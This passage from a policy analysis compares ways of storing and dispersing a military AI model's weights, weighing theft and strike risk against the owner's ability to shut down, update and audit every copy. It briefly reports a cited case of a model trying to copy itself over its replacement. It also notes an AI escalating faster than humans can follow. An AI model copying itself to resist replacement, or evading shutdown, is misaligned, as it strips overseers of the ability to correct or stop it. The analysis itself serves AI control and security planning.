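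| Two running copies, with sealed reserves and a split key | Very good; 0.1% chance of permanent loss | Fair; 4.1% | Fair; 4.0% if either can act alone | Immediate in 91% of cases, otherwise hours or days | Fairly high | Fair |
| Encrypted copies with a split key, none running | Good; 1.1% chance of permanent loss | Very good; 0.1% | Very good until the owner opens one | Hours or days | Low for storage, but needs chips in reserve | Good for locking, weak for deletion |
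| Mobile or concealed sites | Good while secret, poor once exposed | Fair to poor; fewer guards | Fair to poor; harder to supervise | Fast if running, slow if stored | High if running, low if stored | Weak |

These figures don't yet account for the opponent's choice. One way to include it is to divide the cost of an attack by its chance of success, which gives the value that success must exceed for the attack to be worthwhile. For example, a strike that costs 20 and succeeds 6.25 per cent of the time is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 320.

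The table below uses the chances and costs from the payoff example. It assumes that hardening cuts the chance that an attack destroys the single site from 50 to 15 per cent, and it adds a version of the third arrangement with only one running copy. An opponent will probably choose the attack with the lower figure.

| Arrangement | Value at which a strike pays | Value at which theft pays |
|---|---|---|
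| One hardened site | 133 | 200 |
| Seven full running copies | 320 | 33 |
| Two running copies with sealed reserves | 726 | 91 |
| One running copy with sealed reserves | 363 | 160 |
| Encrypted copies with a split key | 181 | 760 |

If success is worth 100, as in the first example, theft is worthwhile against seven running copies and barely worthwhile against two with reserves. Neither attack is worthwhile against the other three arrangements. The seven copies are the hardest to take command of by hijacking only one, but the easiest to steal the weights from. Theft would be even easier if the seven had to share one security budget.

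The hardened site does surprisingly well, but only because the example assumes that hardening works. If a strike had a 25 per cent chance of destroying the site, it would be worthwhile for any target valued above 80. A single site is also the easiest to disrupt without bombs. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that adversaries could attack data centres for military AI through cyberspace or their supply chains, and could stir up local opposition to the sites and the electricity and water projects they depend on. Standards for protecting weights at such a site are also unfinished. In 2026 IFP, an American policy institute, recommended that government agencies agree on guidelines and test them in a government facility.

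Keeping one or two running copies with sealed reserves protects the weights well, but an opponent may only need to take the system offline for a few days. A strike on only the running copies is worthwhile for the opponent if they value the interruption at more than 40 when there is one running copy, or more than 80 when there are two. A second running copy makes an interruption less likely but theft easier, so the choice depends on which the owner fears more.

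If no copies are running, the opponent gets those few days without firing a missile. It could use them to attack something else and try to finish before the key holders met. It might also find threatening two key holders easier than breaking into their safes, which would make theft more attractive than the table suggests.

The second table leaves out concealed sites because their value depends on whether the opponent knows where they are. Suppose a spy has a 20 per cent chance of revealing all four locations. A strike has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each site if the locations are revealed, and a 5 per cent chance if they stay secret. Each site's average chance of destruction is 20 per cent, lower than the 30 per cent at an ordinary site, but the chance of losing all four is 8.2 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for four ordinary sites, because a single leak exposes them all.

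Concealment also works better for a disk than for a running copy. An owner could hide encrypted files or move them around without relying on secrecy alone. A thief who found one would still need the key to read it, and if a spy revealed the hidden sites, an ordinary archive elsewhere could survive.

### Can the owner still control every copy?

To shut down its own system, an owner has to reach every copy, just as an attacking enemy does. Features that protect dispersed copies from the enemy, such as distance, separate networks and secret locations, also make them harder for the owner to reach.

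Suppose each site has a 95 per cent chance of carrying out an order within a day. The chance that every site does so is 81 per cent with four sites, 60 per cent with ten and 36 per cent with 20. The owner faces this risk even if no adversary ever captures anything. If engineers discover that the model misreads a common sensor fault as an attack and order a shutdown, one copy that misses the order could still cause an accident.

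Speed matters most for a system with authority to retaliate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that an AI assigned to maintain strategic deterrence could treat ambiguous signals as threats and escalate faster than people could understand. A recall that takes an hour comes too late to stop a copy that acts within a minute, so the owner has to limit what each copy can do before deployment.

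Updates also take longer with more sites. If an owner repairs a serious flaw at ten sites, one each day, the last site remains vulnerable for nine days after the first is safe. An opponent who learns of the flaw from the first repair can choose to attack the last site. Hendrycks and colleagues note the same problem in critical infrastructure, where operators often take a long time to install security fixes. Updating every site at once closes the gap but could spread a faulty update everywhere, so the owner might update most sites quickly and keep one sealed copy of the previous version.

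Audits have to cover the weights, the software and any extra copies that staff have made. Comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the original's can reveal altered weights, but not a duplicate on another disk. Suppose one of ten sites has such a duplicate, and inspectors visit three sites at random each month and always find a duplicate if the site has one. The chance that they miss it is 70 per cent in the first month and 12 per cent over six months. The owner could inspect all ten sites every month, at more than three times the cost, or keep fewer sites.

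A system that can copy itself would make its copies harder to count. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a case in which a model tried to copy itself over its replacement. An owner should prevent running copies from reading or moving their own weight files, because otherwise even a perfect list of approved sites might not give the true number of copies.

An owner can keep encrypted copies from being used by withholding the key, without contacting the sites that hold them. The owner still can't prove that a host has deleted its file, but an encrypted file matters far less than readable weights. But a host that has already run the model may keep a readable copy of the weights and report that it erased them.

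Hardware could give the owner more control over running copies. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss preventing misuse with AI chips that need a licence to operate and shut down if tampered with. An owner could use the same features at its own distant sites and add automatic erasure on capture, though false alarms could trigger it. None of these measures would help once a thief had moved readable weights to other chips.

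A central off switch is also a new target. Four running copies have a 0.8 per cent chance of all being destroyed. If an opponent has a separate 1 per cent chance of seizing a command that erases them all, the total rises to 1.8 per cent, so the switch more than doubles the risk of losing the system. The owner could require several officials to approve the command, but shutting down a dangerous copy would then take longer. It would be safer to let one official pause the copies and require several to erase them, because an opponent who misused the pause could only stop the system temporarily.
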